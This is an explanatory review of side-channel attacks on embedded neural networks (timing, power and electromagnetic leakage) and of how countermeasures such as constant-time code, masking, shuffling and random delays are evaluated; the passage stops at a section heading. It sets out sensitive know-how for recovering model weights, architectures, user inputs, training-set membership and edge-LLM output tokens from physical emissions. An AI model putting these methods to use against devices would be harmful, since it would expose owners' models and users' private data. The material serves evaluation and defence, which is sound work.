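# Evaluating side-channel countermeasures in embedded machine learning: threat models, profiled and unprofiled attackers, and measurement setups

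## What embedded inference leaks and how designers protect it

A side channel is a physical by-product of computation, such as running time, power draw or electromagnetic emission, that depends on the data or operations a device processes. Cryptographers have studied side channels since the 1990s, because someone with an oscilloscope can recover the key from a smart card even when its cipher is sound. Neural networks now run on similar hardware, such as microcontrollers in wearables and sensors, reconfigurable chips (FPGAs) in cameras, and small accelerators in drones. Companies that train these networks often want to keep them secret, and users may want to keep their data private. A countermeasure is a change to hardware or software meant to reduce what an observer can learn from side channels. Evaluating one means measuring how much an observer can still learn once it is in place.

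### Inference, one neuron at a time

Training a neural network takes large datasets and powerful machines, and it normally happens elsewhere. The small device only performs inference, which means computing the network's answer to an input, such as an image or a second of sound, using numbers fixed during training. Nearly all of this computation consists of repeating one operation.

Take a neuron with three inputs, the example that Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of physical attacks on neural networks, use to illustrate the subject. The neuron multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds up the products and adds a constant b, the bias:

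c = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + b

With inputs 0.5, −1 and 2, weights 0.8, 0.3 and −0.1, and a bias of 0.2, the products are 0.4, −0.3 and −0.2, and c is 0.1. The neuron then passes c through an activation function, a fixed nonlinear rule. Without one, a stack of layers would be no more powerful than a single weighted sum. The most common activation function, ReLU, returns c if it is positive and zero otherwise, so here it returns 0.1. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶜ), would return about 0.52. The result becomes an input to the next layer. In a classifier, the last layer usually applies softmax, which turns its numbers into probabilities for labels such as "dog" and "cat". Convolutional networks, common for images, slide a small grid of weights across the picture, but each step is still a weighted sum.

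A simple microcontroller does these multiplications one after another, so each product is stored briefly in a register or in memory. Each product combines a weight the owner may want to keep secret with an input the user may want to keep secret.

Embedded inference can leak the network's architecture, its parameters and the user's data. The architecture is the number, types and sizes of the layers, along with their activation functions. The parameters are the weights and biases, which Horváth and colleagues rank as the most valuable part because anyone who has both them and the architecture can run an exact copy. The user's data includes both inputs (a face, a medical scan) and outputs (a name, a diagnosis). In *CSI Neural Network*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) recovered an input from a single recording of a network whose weights they already knew. They needed at least 20 multiplications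 involving the same input value, which any network of moderate size provides. To recover outputs, Horváth and colleagues trained a classifier on the electromagnetic emissions of an FPGA accelerator while it read handwritten digits. The classifier identified the right digit 88.6% of the time with no knowledge of the network's architecture or weights. A countermeasure can protect one asset and leave the others exposed. Scrambling the weights, for example, does not hide the number of layers.

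### Why time, power and emission depend on the data

In 1996 Kocher, in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, listed the usual reasons running time varies: code that skips unnecessary work, branches, cache hits, and instructions such as multiplication and division that take longer for some values than for others. Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019), in *CSI NN*, the published version of the 2018 work, timed four activation functions on an 8-bit microcontroller, 2,000 times each. ReLU took about 6 microseconds on average, tanh 185, the sigmoid 189 and softmax 814. Tanh alone ranged from 52 to 211 microseconds depending on its input. An attacker who can measure time precisely can therefore learn which function the designer chose and something about its input.

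Power draw depends on data because transistors use energy when they switch. For CMOS, the technology of nearly all digital chips, *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra, 2025) gives the switching power as αCV²f, where C is the electrical capacitance that the circuit charges, V the supply voltage and f the switching frequency. These three stay roughly constant while a given chip runs, but the activity factor α changes with the data, because the number of bits that flip when one value replaces another depends on the values. The same moving charges produce changing magnetic fields, which a small antenna near the chip can pick up. A recording of this electromagnetic side channel also shows how long each operation took.

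A trace is one recorded series of measurements, usually covering one inference or part of one. *Differential Power Analysis*, the 1999 paper by Kocher, Jaffe and Jun that made power measurement a standard method of attack, gives the example of a one-millisecond operation that yields a trace of 5,000 points when sampled five million times a second. Leakage is statistical dependence of the traces on a secret value, or on data that the device processes together with it.

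To look for leakage of a particular value, an analyst often needs a leakage model, which is an assumed rule linking the processed value to the measurement. The simplest is the Hamming weight, the number of bits that are 1, so 10110010 has a weight of 4. Batina and colleagues used it because the data wires on their microcontrollers return to all zeros before every instruction, so the number of 1s equals the number of wires that switch. For FPGAs and graphics processors, researchers more often use the Hamming distance, the number of bits that change between the old value and the new one. Going from 10110010 to 11011001 changes five. An attack built on a bad model can fail for reasons unrelated to the countermeasure, making the device look safer than it is.

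Side-channel signals are small. On one smart card, Kocher, Jaffe and Jun found that a single bit shifted the current by about 40 microamperes, several times less than the ordinary variation at that point in the trace. Averaging reveals such effects because unrelated noise shrinks with the square root of the number of traces, so a hundred times as many traces cuts the noise tenfold. Researchers therefore often express a countermeasure's strength as the number of traces an attack needs. A defence that reduces the leakage without removing it raises that number, but an attacker who collects enough traces can still succeed.

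### The countermeasure families

Constant-time code takes the same time whatever the data. The programmer removes branches that depend on secret values and avoids instructions whose execution time varies. For the sigmoid and similar activation functions, Batina and colleagues suggest adapting the constant-time exponentiation already used in public-key cryptography. Kocher warned in 1996 that fixed timing is hard to achieve, since compilers and caches reintroduce variation the programmer doesn't know about, and that it is slow, since every operation must take as long as the slowest. It also does little to reduce leakage through the other two channels, because a multiplication that always takes the same time still flips more bits for some numbers than for others.

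Masking splits each sensitive value into random shares, so that no single share depends on the value. To hold the weight 13 in a byte, a device can draw the random number 200 and store 200 and 69, which add up to 13 once the sum wraps around at 256. It draws a fresh number for the next inference. An observer who sees only one share learns nothing about 13. Weighted sums are easy to mask because the device can multiply each share by the input separately and add the results at the end. ReLU is harder because whether a number is positive depends on both shares together, so designers have to build special circuits or routines for it. Formal security proofs are a large part of masking's appeal, but they assume that the shares do not mix in the physical signal, and real chips can break that assumption. Masking also does not stop an analyst from combining two points of a trace, one for each share.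 In 1999, Kocher and colleagues were already describing analyses that combine several points. Masking also requires considerable extra random numbers, running time and chip area.

Hiding leaves the dependence in place but makes it harder to locate or see. Shuffling changes the order of operations. The neuron with three inputs can do its multiplications in six different orders, and a layer of a hundred neurons has vastly more, so an observer no longer knows which weight a given moment in the trace belongs to. Random delays change when each operation happens. Random skipping omits a randomly chosen part of the multiplications in each inference. One missing step would corrupt a cipher's whole output, but a network's answer seldom depends on one product, so skipping can make the trace harder to interpret with only a small loss of accuracy. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi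 and Mohammadi, 2025) also lists dummy operations, noise generators, metal shielding and logic that switches the same number of bits every time. Every countermeasure it lists requires extra time, power, area or money.

Random delays make timing attacks harder because the number of measurements needed grows with the square of the noise. In Kocher's example, an attack succeeds with 1,000 measurements against a device whose timing varies with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. Adding a random delay with a standard deviation of one second raises that number to roughly ten million. Few attackers could collect that many, but Kocher did not consider the margin adequate by cryptographic standards. The average delay would also have to be several seconds, which is too slow for a voice-controlled gadget. The 1999 paper was more critical of randomised timing and ordering. It reported that several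 vulnerable products had passed review because the reviewers processed their data naively, and it recommended that reviewers be able to switch such defences off.

### From smart cards to CSI NN

Side-channel research began with ciphers. Kocher's 1996 paper showed that precisely timing private-key operations could expose an entire key, although intuition suggested they would leak only a few bits. Three years later, Kocher, Jaffe and Jun reported that they had extracted keys from almost 50 different products by power analysis. Commercial testing followed. In *Design and Validation Strategies for Obtaining Assurance in Countermeasures to Power Analysis*, Kocher (2005) pointed out that extracting a key proves a device insecure, but failing to extract it proves rather little, and how much it proves depends on the tester's skill. Kocher also noted that some vendors picked weaker laboratories because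 they were cheaper and passed more products.

Researchers began using side channels to attack neural networks around 2018. Hua and colleagues worked out the structure of two well-known image networks from memory access and timing, and Wei and colleagues recovered input images from the power draw of an FPGA accelerator. Each attack exploited a peculiarity of its target. Hua and colleagues relied on the hardware skipping zeros to get information about the weights, while Wei and colleagues relied on a particular buffer.

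CSI NN, which appeared as a preprint in October 2018 and at the USENIX Security conference in August 2019, extended the question to ordinary networks on common microcontrollers. Batina and colleagues compiled networks written in C for an 8-bit ATmega328P and a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3. They opened the chip's package to get a cleaner signal and held an electromagnetic probe over it. Their attacker is passive, knows the inputs and has no access to the training data. They used timing and electromagnetic emissions to recover the activation functions, the numbers of layers and neurons, and the weights. Their targets had no side-channel protection because they knew of no public neural network implementation that had any. They proposed shuffling, masking and constant-time activation functions as countermeasures but did not test them. In 2024, Horváth and colleagues tabulated 27 papers on physical attacks,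 and the general threat model they drew from them still assumed a device without countermeasures.

### How testing a network differs from testing a cipher

Researchers who test countermeasures took most of their methods from cryptography, and these methods don't fit neural networks perfectly. An AES key, the secret in the most widely used cipher, has at most 256 bits, and a guess at it is either right or wrong. A network can have millions of parameters or, as Mohammadi and colleagues note, billions, and a guess at any of them can be nearly right. In one CSI NN experiment, the true weight was 0.89 and the analysis returned 0.890625. Batina and colleagues reasonably counted this as a success, although a cryptographer would call it a failure. The bits of a weight also differ in importance. The usual 32-bit format has one bit for the sign, eight for the scale and 23 for the fraction. An error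 in the sign makes the weight badly wrong, while an error in the last few fraction bits has no noticeable effect in practice. Evaluators therefore have to state how close a guess must be for the weight to count as recovered.

Inference also produces long traces. One of the CSI NN targets was a modest network with hidden layers of 50, 30, 20 and 50 neurons and about 6,000 weights. A single inference took 9.8 milliseconds and filled a trace of about 4.6 million points, compared with 5,000 in the textbook example. The oscilloscope could not easily capture the whole run at a useful resolution, so the team measured two layers at a time and realigned the traces for each neuron they studied. Larger networks are even harder to capture. An evaluator will usually have to choose which part of the computation to measure, and finding no leakage in one layer is not evidence that the others are secure.

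CSI NN suggests that an imperfect copy of a network can work almost as well as the original. A recovered network for handwritten digits scored 98.15%, against 98.16% for the original, and a small image classifier scored 78.11%, against 78.47%. Horváth and colleagues doubt that this carries over to bigger models, because an error in one layer distorts the values the attacker needs to recover the next. To simulate this, they added random errors to the weights of larger networks. MobileNet, a compact image classifier, kept its accuracy above 77.8% only while the correlation between true and altered weights stayed above 0.9994, which they judged to be beyond existing attacks. DenseNet-121 tolerated more error despite having over four times as many layers, so depth alone does not determine how much error a network can tolerate. The simulations used no side-channel traces and measured only how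 well the altered networks worked without further training. An attacker with some data can train an inaccurate copy further, and even inaccurate weights can help someone craft inputs that fool the original. A countermeasure that makes the stolen weights less accurate may therefore stop a competitor who wants a finished product but barely hinder one who is willing to train the copy further.

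## What an attacker is assumed to know and be able to do

A threat model is the stated list of what the attacker wants, knows, controls and can measure. A test of a countermeasure gives evidence only about that attacker. A defence that stops a stranger who gets one minute near a device may do nothing against a customer who owns it, has read its code and can leave an oscilloscope running for a week.

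### The parts of a threat model

Who the attacker is depends largely on the asset. An attacker who wants the model's weights can often buy the product and study it for as long as they like, but one who wants another person's medical scan has to be near that person's device while it processes the scan, and may get only one trace. Horváth and colleagues describe a case in between, in which a hospital employee attaches an electromagnetic probe to a portable ultrasound machine to steal its neural network.

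Physical access covers how close the attacker can get, for how long, and whether they may alter the device. Batina and colleagues opened the chip's package, which an owner can do but a passer-by can't. In *PermuteV*, Narkthong and Xu (2025) treat electromagnetic measurement as the main danger for small devices because a probe only has to be near the chip, while they say measuring power requires modifying the device. They exclude attacks by malicious software because these devices usually run a single program or a very simple operating system.

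An attacker may choose the inputs, merely know them, or know nothing about them. Most attacks on weights fail without the input values. In the earlier example, the neuron's first input is 0.5 and its first weight is 0.8. To check the guess 0.8 against the traces, the attacker needs the input 0.5 to compute the value the device would have stored, 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

An attacker who can see the network's outputs can compare a stolen copy with the original, and may not need the side channel at all. Liu, van Hoek and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions Through Physical Side Channel* that someone who can submit inputs and read the outputs can train an imitation of the network from those pairs alone. No side-channel countermeasure prevents this, so protecting the weights matters most where the attacker needs their exact values or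 the device reveals little of its output.

Some attackers know the architecture from the start. An attacker who also knows the code knows the order of the multiplications, the number format and the instructions that process the numbers. Liu and colleagues call attacks that rely on such details "design-informed" and include most earlier attacks on user data in this category.

Finally, the attacker may know that the countermeasure exists, how it works, how its designer configured it, or even which random numbers it drew during a particular inference. Cryptographers normally assume the attacker knows everything except the key and those random numbers. They call this Kerckhoffs's principle, and they follow it because designs leak and people can take products apart.

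### Which secret requires which knowledge

Horváth and colleagues sorted the 27 attack papers in their survey by what each attacker needed. Three "generic capabilities" apply throughout:

- G1: the attacker is physically close to the device, and the device has no countermeasures.
- G2: the attacker can collect and analyse power and electromagnetic traces.
- G3: the attacker has a profiling device identical to the target, on which to learn how it leaks.

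Many of the attacks use less than G3 allows. Correlation methods, which are the most common in work on weights, can work from the target's own traces. The three are more safely read as an upper limit on what the surveyed attackers had than as a list of what each one needed.

The attacker may also need other knowledge, depending on which secret they want. To recover the architecture, they may need to know the dimensions and values of the input (A1), although five of the 12 papers that target only the architecture don't require this. To recover the parameters, they may need the input's dimensions and values (P1), the architecture (P2) and the hardware design (P3). To recover the input, they may need its dimensions (I1), the architecture (I2) and the parameters (I3).

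These objectives depend on one another. All 11 of the papers that recover parameters need the architecture. Four extract it from the device first, and seven take it as given. The attacker needs the architecture for the same reason as the inputs, which is to predict what the device stores at a given moment. That prediction requires knowing which weight is combined with which input, and the architecture determines the pairing.

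Every attack in the survey that recovers the architecture assumes the network follows a common design, for example that it uses one of four activation functions and has square kernels (the grids of weights in convolutional layers). Horváth and colleagues tested the assumption of square kernels on a commercial FPGA accelerator. A 1×4 kernel and a 2×2 kernel, each with four weights, produced nearly identical traces, so an attacker who considers only square kernels could choose the wrong shape and then also fail to recover the weights. The two kernels differed slightly in running time, but this helps only an attacker who considers 1×4 kernels.

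Recovering inputs depends less on knowing the other secrets. Of the five papers that recover inputs, two require the parameters, because they reconstruct individual pixel values by the same kind of prediction used to recover weights, but with the weights known and the inputs guessed. Any error in the weights therefore carries over into the reconstructed image. The other three papers require less knowledge and mostly recover less detail, such as the outline of a handwritten digit.

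Liu and colleagues see a contradiction in input-recovery attacks that need the model's parameters, because the attacker has to control the input to extract the parameters, and someone who controls the input has no need to recover it. This objection is right for a single device. It mostly doesn't apply to mass-produced devices, since an attacker could extract the weights from a unit they own and then take side-channel measurements from someone else's unit that holds the same weights. A paper on input recovery should therefore state whether the attack involves one device or two.

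Hiding the architecture would protect the weights only if the attacker had no other way to learn it. Horváth and colleagues note that deployed networks mostly come from a limited set of common designs, and that manufacturers sometimes publish which one they use. Anyone testing protection for the weights does better to assume that the attacker knows the architecture.

### Adding the countermeasure to the model

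G1 rules out countermeasures, so a researcher who tests one can't adopt the taxonomy unchanged. They have to replace the second half of G1 with a statement of what the attacker knows about the defence.

Three recent papers make different assumptions about the attacker. Narkthong and Xu built a processor that shuffles the steps of a loop. *Double Strike* (Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues, 2026) examines MACPruning, a countermeasure that Ding and colleagues proposed in 2025, which randomly skips multiplications, but only the less important ones in the first layer. *Guess My Weight* (Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on an unprotected network, and is a useful comparison because it describes the attacker in detail.

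| Part of the threat model | Narkthong and Xu | Casalino and colleagues | Fillo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | Architecture and weights; the experiments concern weights | Weights | One weight, the first in the first layer |
| Measurement | Electromagnetic, with physical access | Power or electromagnetic, on site or remote | Power |
| Inputs | Attacker chooses them | Attacker chooses them | Attacker chooses them |
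| Outputs | Visible | Visible | Not mentioned |
| Architecture | Not mentioned | Known | Known |
| Code | Not mentioned | Known in full | Attacker knows where the targeted multiplication occurs |
| Second device | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Same type, and the attacker can load any weights |
| Countermeasure | Shuffling; attacker's knowledge not mentioned | Random skipping; attacker knows the design but not which inputs count as important | None |

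The gaps in the first column can be traced to earlier work. Narkthong and Xu state that they use the threat model of three earlier papers, including CSI NN, whose targets had no protection. A threat model written for undefended devices doesn't cover what the attacker knows about a defence, and that omission carried over. The attacker in their experiment predicts the running total as if the loop still ran in its normal order, and so makes no use of knowing that the processor shuffles it. The design is public, so an attacker could know about the shuffling, but the experiment doesn't test how well such an attacker would do.

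Narkthong and Xu don't state whether the attacker knows the starting value of their random number generator, which they fixed so that others could reproduce the results. They expect a better generator to make the processor more secure, so they call their measurements a lower bound on its security. But such a bound means little until the reader knows what the attacker may do.

Casalino and colleagues adopt the threat model from Ding and colleagues' original MACPruning paper, which gives the attacker full knowledge of the implementation. Ding and colleagues' analysis overlooked what that knowledge allows. In the new tests, an attack that ignored the countermeasure's design recovered three of 25 important weights, while one that used it recovered 24. A generous threat model is not enough if the tests don't use everything it grants the attacker. However, Casalino and colleagues attacked their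 own reconstruction of the code, because Ding and colleagues had not released the original.

### Help that enters through the experiment

An experiment can also give the attacker advantages that the threat model doesn't list. Horváth and colleagues complain that researchers seldom examine these assumptions critically. Three such assumptions recur in work on weights.

The attacker is assumed to know a limited range of possible weights. If the weights lie in an interval of length L and the attacker wants them to a precision p, there are about L/p candidates for each. Fillo and colleagues began their search with the interval from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.0001, which makes 40,001 candidates. An interval from −200 to 200 would have made about four million. Limiting the range also excludes some wrong candidates that look right. In the usual floating-point format, doubling or halving a number changes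 only the bits for its scale, so such numbers leave similar traces. The true weight was 1.43. The search would have considered 21 versions of it, each double the one before, but the upper limit of 2 excluded ten. Trained weights tend to be small, so a real attacker could guess a sensible range, but would never find the true value if that range were too narrow. In this experiment the researchers wrote the weight into the firmware themselves, and it lay inside the interval they searched.

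Another assumption is that the attacker already knows the earlier weights. A neuron adds up its products one after another, so after the second multiplication the device holds x₁w₁ + x₂w₂, and predicting that sum for a guess at w₂ requires w₁. Attackers accept this dependence because trying all combinations at once is infeasible. With 40,000 candidates for each weight, a 3×3 kernel would need about 360,000 guesses one weight at a time, but 40,000⁹, or roughly 10⁴¹, for all nine together. However, when weights are recovered one at a time, a single mistake spoils the predictions for all the weights that follow.

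Casalino and colleagues removed that risk by giving the attack the correct values of all the earlier weights, as they state openly. They also left out the first weight of every neuron, because finding it depends on how well the attacker can tell the true value from others that fit the traces. In one of the five neurons, the attack did not reliably find the second weight, even with the countermeasure switched off. A real attacker might have carried that error through the rest of the neuron, but in the experiment the attack on the third weight started from the correct value. The attack therefore recovered the 24 weights separately, each time knowing the earlier ones, rather than in one uninterrupted extraction. This matters less for judging MACPruning, because the comparison attack, which ignored MACPruning's design, was given the same correct values.

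Narkthong and Xu tested their processor against an attacker who is given the earlier weights and one who is not. On the processor's weaker setting, the attack recovered ten of 16 weights when the earlier ones were supplied, and only the first when they were not. They call the first attacker "white-box" and the second "black-box". Elsewhere in security, a white-box attacker knows how the system works inside, but neither of theirs uses any knowledge of the shuffling. A reader told only that the processor underwent white-box testing could easily think the test was harder than it was.

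The third kind of help is control over the input. Horváth and colleagues point out that an attack that needs carefully chosen inputs assumes a stronger attacker than one that only needs known inputs. All three papers in the table list this control, but their experiments make it very exact. Fillo and colleagues sent a number straight from a computer to the first input of the network and held the other six at 0.5. Casalino and colleagues supplied 50,000 random images in each experiment, and Narkthong and Xu supplied a million random inputs. A person holding pictures up to a smart camera controls the network's input much less exactly, because the lens, the lighting and the sensor all affect the numbers that reach the first layer. Attackers who can feed data in through a connector or replace the sensor have control closer to that in the experiments. Whether they can do this depends on the whole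 product, not just the chip.

An evaluation can reasonably make generous assumptions about the attacker, because a countermeasure that withstands someone given the earlier weights and free choice of inputs should also withstand someone who has neither. If the attack succeeds, it shows that the device leaks, but an attacker without that help might have failed.

### When the secret is the user's data

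Attacks on user data change several of these assumptions. Horváth and colleagues observe that a device typically processes a given input only once, since no two frames from a security camera are the same. An attacker therefore can't average thousands of traces, and a countermeasure that works by raising the number of traces needed has to be evaluated in some other way. The attackers in the following three studies compensate by learning beforehand from a similar device. None of the studies tested a countermeasure.

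Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker seldom needs the whole input. Learning that a patient's scan shows a certain disease is enough to violate the patient's privacy. They criticize earlier attacks for assuming that the attacker knows the weights, the hardware or software design, or the exact clock cycle of each operation. Their own attack, ScaAR, needs none of this knowledge. It assumes a passive attacker who gets near the device at least once, has a sufficiently similar device to practise on, and does not know the parameters, input or output. It also assumes that the side channel is unprotected. Their example is a hidden antenna beside a locked phone that is sorting its owner's photographs.

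The experiments used an FPGA board and a Raspberry Pi 3, a single-board computer, and the attacker tried to learn which of ten classes an image belonged to. From one trace per image, ScaAR identified the right class in 45.6% to 96.3% of cases, depending on the device, the network and the images, compared with 10% for guessing. When the researchers took one setup apart and mounted it again, accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 80.0%. The conditions were easier for an attacker than those around a phone, because the boards ran one inference task at a time and the team slowed the Raspberry Pi's processor to 600 MHz to suit the oscilloscope.

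Liu and colleagues also recorded a small language model on a Raspberry Pi 5. They could tell from the length of the trace how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model had produced, and they could distinguish two tokens with a statistical test. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026) turns this into an attack on a larger model, LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct, on the same type of computer. The attacker holds a probe near the processor, has no access to its software and has trained on a reference device. The model's weights are public, so this attacker does not need to steal them, as the attackers in the table do.

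When the attack had to pick which of 50 sensitive keywords, such as the names of diseases, the model was producing, it was right 97.2% of the time. A second version ranks all 128,256 tokens in the model's vocabulary. For words it had trained on, it ranked the right token first in 94.3% of cases. For new words, it never ranked the right token in the top five but had it in the top 100 in 67% of cases, which is often enough to reveal the subject of a conversation, though not its wording. A third version reconstructed the user's prompt and got the keyword exactly right 88.7% of the time.

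The experiment was much narrower than the threat model. For the main dataset, every prompt used the same sentence, asking the model to say "hello" and one keyword, so there was little to reconstruct apart from that word. The keyword always came second in the reply. The researchers fixed the processor's speed, and their own program signalled when the relevant computation began. They state that a real attacker would not have this signal, and they expect pattern matching to replace it. So far, the results show that the emissions contain the information, but not that someone could follow an ordinary conversation.

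Sanjaya and Mishra (2026), in *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*, consider a different secret, whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a network on patients with one disease, membership alone reveals the diagnosis. The attacker already has the record and can submit it to the device repeatedly; the researchers averaged five measurements per input. The attacker also knows the architecture and the record's true class, has similar data that wasn't used to train the network, and owns an identical device. The attacker doesn't need the parameters or any output, not even the predicted label, so a manufacturer can't prevent the attack by hiding the network's output alone.

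Sanjaya and Mishra measured success by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. Over 16 combinations of network, image set and microcontroller, the values ranged from 0.578 to 0.907. The highest came from a network that had largely memorised its training data, classifying 93.9% of its training images correctly but only 19.0% of new ones. Few companies would sell a network that performed so poorly on new images. On handwritten digits, where the networks classified new images well, the values stayed between 0.578 and 0.62. The strongest signal came near the end of the inference, where the device picks the label with the highest score. MACPruning protects only the first layer, so even a flawless version would not change that step.

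## Attackers who measure only time

A timing attacker measures only how long a computation takes. How much the attacker can learn depends on what they can time.

Some attackers time the whole inference from outside, from input to output, and get one number per inference. Others time single operations from a power or electromagnetic trace, in which a multiplication looks different from an activation function. They need the same equipment as a power attacker but use the trace only to measure time. A third group runs software on the same device and times its own memory accesses, whose speed depends on what the network has left in a shared cache. Dizani (2025) notes that one such attack on network architectures depended on particular machine learning libraries and on sharing a machine with the network. Attackers in this group cannot run their software on a microcontroller that runs only a single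 program.

### What time alone has revealed

An attacker can estimate a network's depth from its total running time. In *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels*, Duddu, Samanta and colleagues (2018) assumed an attacker who can query the network and has access to the same type of processor. They trained a statistical model on the running times of networks of known depth, then used its estimate of the target's depth to narrow an automated search for a similar network. The copy came within 5% of the original's accuracy. The experiments used networks resembling VGG, a standard design, and ran them on ordinary processors of the kind found in cloud servers.

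That second restriction matters. The time a convolutional layer takes grows with its number of multiplications, which is

output width × output height × output channels × filter width × filter height × input channels

where channels are the parallel grids of numbers that the layer reads and produces. Doubling both channel counts quadruples the result, so one wide layer can take as long as four narrow ones. An attacker who can't assume a family of designs would have many combinations of depth and width to choose from.

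Nakai, Suzuki and Fujino (2021), in *Timing Black-Box Attacks*, timed whole inferences on two microcontrollers to craft adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a network misclassify them. The model is encrypted and the device outputs only a label, but inference time varied with the number of active neurons, and this was enough to guide the changes and cause misclassifications. The researchers traced the leak to the activation functions by replacing them with constant-time versions. They make the generous assumption that the attacker can obtain the timing by modifying the code on the device, although they say power or electromagnetic measurements would also work.

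Timing single operations reveals much more. Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (2021), in *Leaky Nets*, read these times from power traces of an 8-bit ATmega328P, an ARM Cortex-M0+ and a custom RISC-V chip. None of the three has floating-point hardware, so software routines do the arithmetic. On all three chips, multiplication time depended on the fraction bits of the operands, and ReLU took a different time for positive and negative inputs. The attacker chooses the inputs and already knows the numbers of layers and neurons. In an example with five weights and a bias, the attack recovered every fraction to within 0.5%, but every value came out four times too large. With ReLU, this error does little harm to the attacker's copy of the network, because the neuron's output is also four times too large and the next layer's weights can compensate.

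How easily an attacker could recover the user's input depended on the chip. On the ATmega328P, Maji and colleagues reconstructed their test images exactly, partly from the time the chip took to convert whole numbers to floating point. The conversion time leaked almost nothing on the Cortex-M0+ and was constant on the RISC-V chip, which made the same approach difficult on both. A timing result from one microcontroller therefore can't replace a test on another. The experimental setup also made the attack easier, because the team switched off the chips' other functions and used a signal to mark where each operation began and ended.

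*Reverse-Engineering Deep Neural Networks Using Floating-Point Timing Side-Channels* (Gongye, Fei and Wahl, 2020) recovered weights more precisely, though on a desktop processor. The attack uses subnormal numbers, which are nonzero numbers closer to zero than about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. An Intel i7-7700 took 124 cycles for most multiplications involving one, against 10 for ordinary numbers. The attacker knows the architecture, chooses the inputs, sees the outputs and can time each layer. In under an hour, the attack copied a network that recognizes handwritten digits, and the copy matched the original's accuracy of 96.04%. Subnormal operations were also slow on an ARM Cortex-A9, but the effect was weaker. The attack needs extremely small inputs, which a device that accepts only 8-bit pixels would never process.

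Shortcuts that save energy can also leak information through timing. Some networks skip multiplications by zero, and Maji and colleagues used the time saved to reconstruct images of handwritten digits, whose backgrounds are all zeros. The method doesn't work for general images. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an attack that uses the time saved to predict a network's classification.

### Constant-time code and how to test it

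The easy defence is to add random delays. *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (Breier, Jap and colleagues, 2023) proposed this for activation functions. Tyvodar, Rechberger and colleagues (2026), a team that included all four of the 2023 researchers, broke a version of this defence in *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers*. They added delays to ReLU, sigmoid and tanh on an ARM Cortex-M4 until the plotted timings were indistinguishable by eye. They then assumed a profiled attacker, who had collected 10,000 timings of each delayed function beforehand. The averages were 9.96, 12.38 and 14.52 microseconds, each with a standard deviation of about 4.5. The attacker could clearly identify the correct function after roughly 2,000 new timings.

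Based on the published averages, an attacker would probably need far fewer timings. Averaging 200 timings reduces the uncertainty to about 0.3 microseconds, while the average times of the two closest functions differ by 2.1 microseconds.

Constant-time code is the usual defence because it removes the timing dependence instead of hiding it with noise. The Tyvodar versions calculate every possible result each time and select one with bit operations, without branching. They replace the exponential function with a fixed formula. They also add useless arithmetic to ReLU, because a ReLU that always took 12 cycles would still be easy to distinguish from a sigmoid that always took 88. The table gives average times in microseconds, with the range in brackets where it was wide or separately reported.

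| Function | ATmega328P, unprotected (Batina and colleagues) | Cortex-M4, unprotected (Tyvodar and colleagues) | Cortex-M4, constant-time (Tyvodar and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 6.0 (5.9–6.1) | 0.14 | 1.05 |
| Sigmoid | 189 (152–222) | 2.63 | 1.05 |
| Tanh | 185 (52–211) | 4.80 | 1.05 |

The defence made ReLU about seven times slower but sped up the other two, because the fixed formula takes less computation than the standard library's exponential. Maji and colleagues and Nakai and colleagues had both built constant-time activation functions in 2021, although Tyvodar and colleagues describe the 2023 delays as the only earlier timing countermeasure for such functions that they know of.

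In a further test, five functions, including the newer GELU and Swish, took 108 cycles on every whole-number input from −500 to 500, with each input run five times. This tested GELU's formula on only seven of the 1,001 inputs, because the code uses the formula only between −3.6 and 3.6 and otherwise returns zero or the input itself. The team's inspection of the compiled code is therefore better evidence here than the timings. Inspection also matters because the compiler can undo the protection. An ordinary conditional expression became constant-time instructions for ReLU but not for the other functions, and the team warns that optimising a whole program at once may bring branches back. A constant-time claim therefore applies to a particular compiled program on a particular chip.

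With interrupts off, the Cortex-M4's cycle counter is so regular that one differing count would have disproved the claim. Timings on most devices are noisier, so evaluators need statistics. A common tool is dudect, which Reparaz, Balasch and Verbauwhede introduced in *Dude, Is My Code Constant Time?* (2017). The evaluator chooses two classes of input that ought to take the same time, and the tool runs the code many times on each. It then calculates a t statistic, the difference between the two average times relative to the noise. Reparaz and colleagues treat a value above 10 as strong evidence of a leak.

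Their examples show why the number of timings matters. A standard routine for comparing passwords scored 1,271 after 370,000 timings. A cryptographic routine with a deliberate flaw scored only 0.36 after about 10,000 timings, then 8.22 after about 20,000, and soon exceeded 20. An evaluator who stopped at 10,000 would have missed the flaw. A sound comparison routine still scored below 3 after 70 million timings. The method also suits small devices. Reparaz ran the timed code on an embedded ARM7TDMI processor and computed the statistics on a separate computer.

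For a neural network, the choice of classes depends on which secret is being protected. To test for leaks of the user's data, the evaluator keeps the weights fixed and compares two kinds of input. To test for leaks of the weights, they compare two sets of weights on the same inputs. If the classes are too alike, the test can miss a leak. For example, two batches of random images would send similar mixtures of positive and negative numbers to ReLU, so a leaky version could pass. Comparing positive with negative numbers would expose the leak.

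*SILENT* (2025), a paper on the statistics of timing tests, says that a pass applies only to the input classes tested. Both classes must also be measured in the same way. *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates* (2025), which tested proposed digital signature schemes, warns that a biased setup produces false leaks. CRoCS, a security research group at Masaryk University, points out that dudect measures only total time, so it cannot distinguish two code paths that take equally long. An attacker who can see single operations in a trace might tell them apart. Other tools avoid measurement noise by examining the code. *DALC-CT* (2026), for example, records the instructions that a program executes for different secrets and compares them.

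### Why timing and power need separate tests

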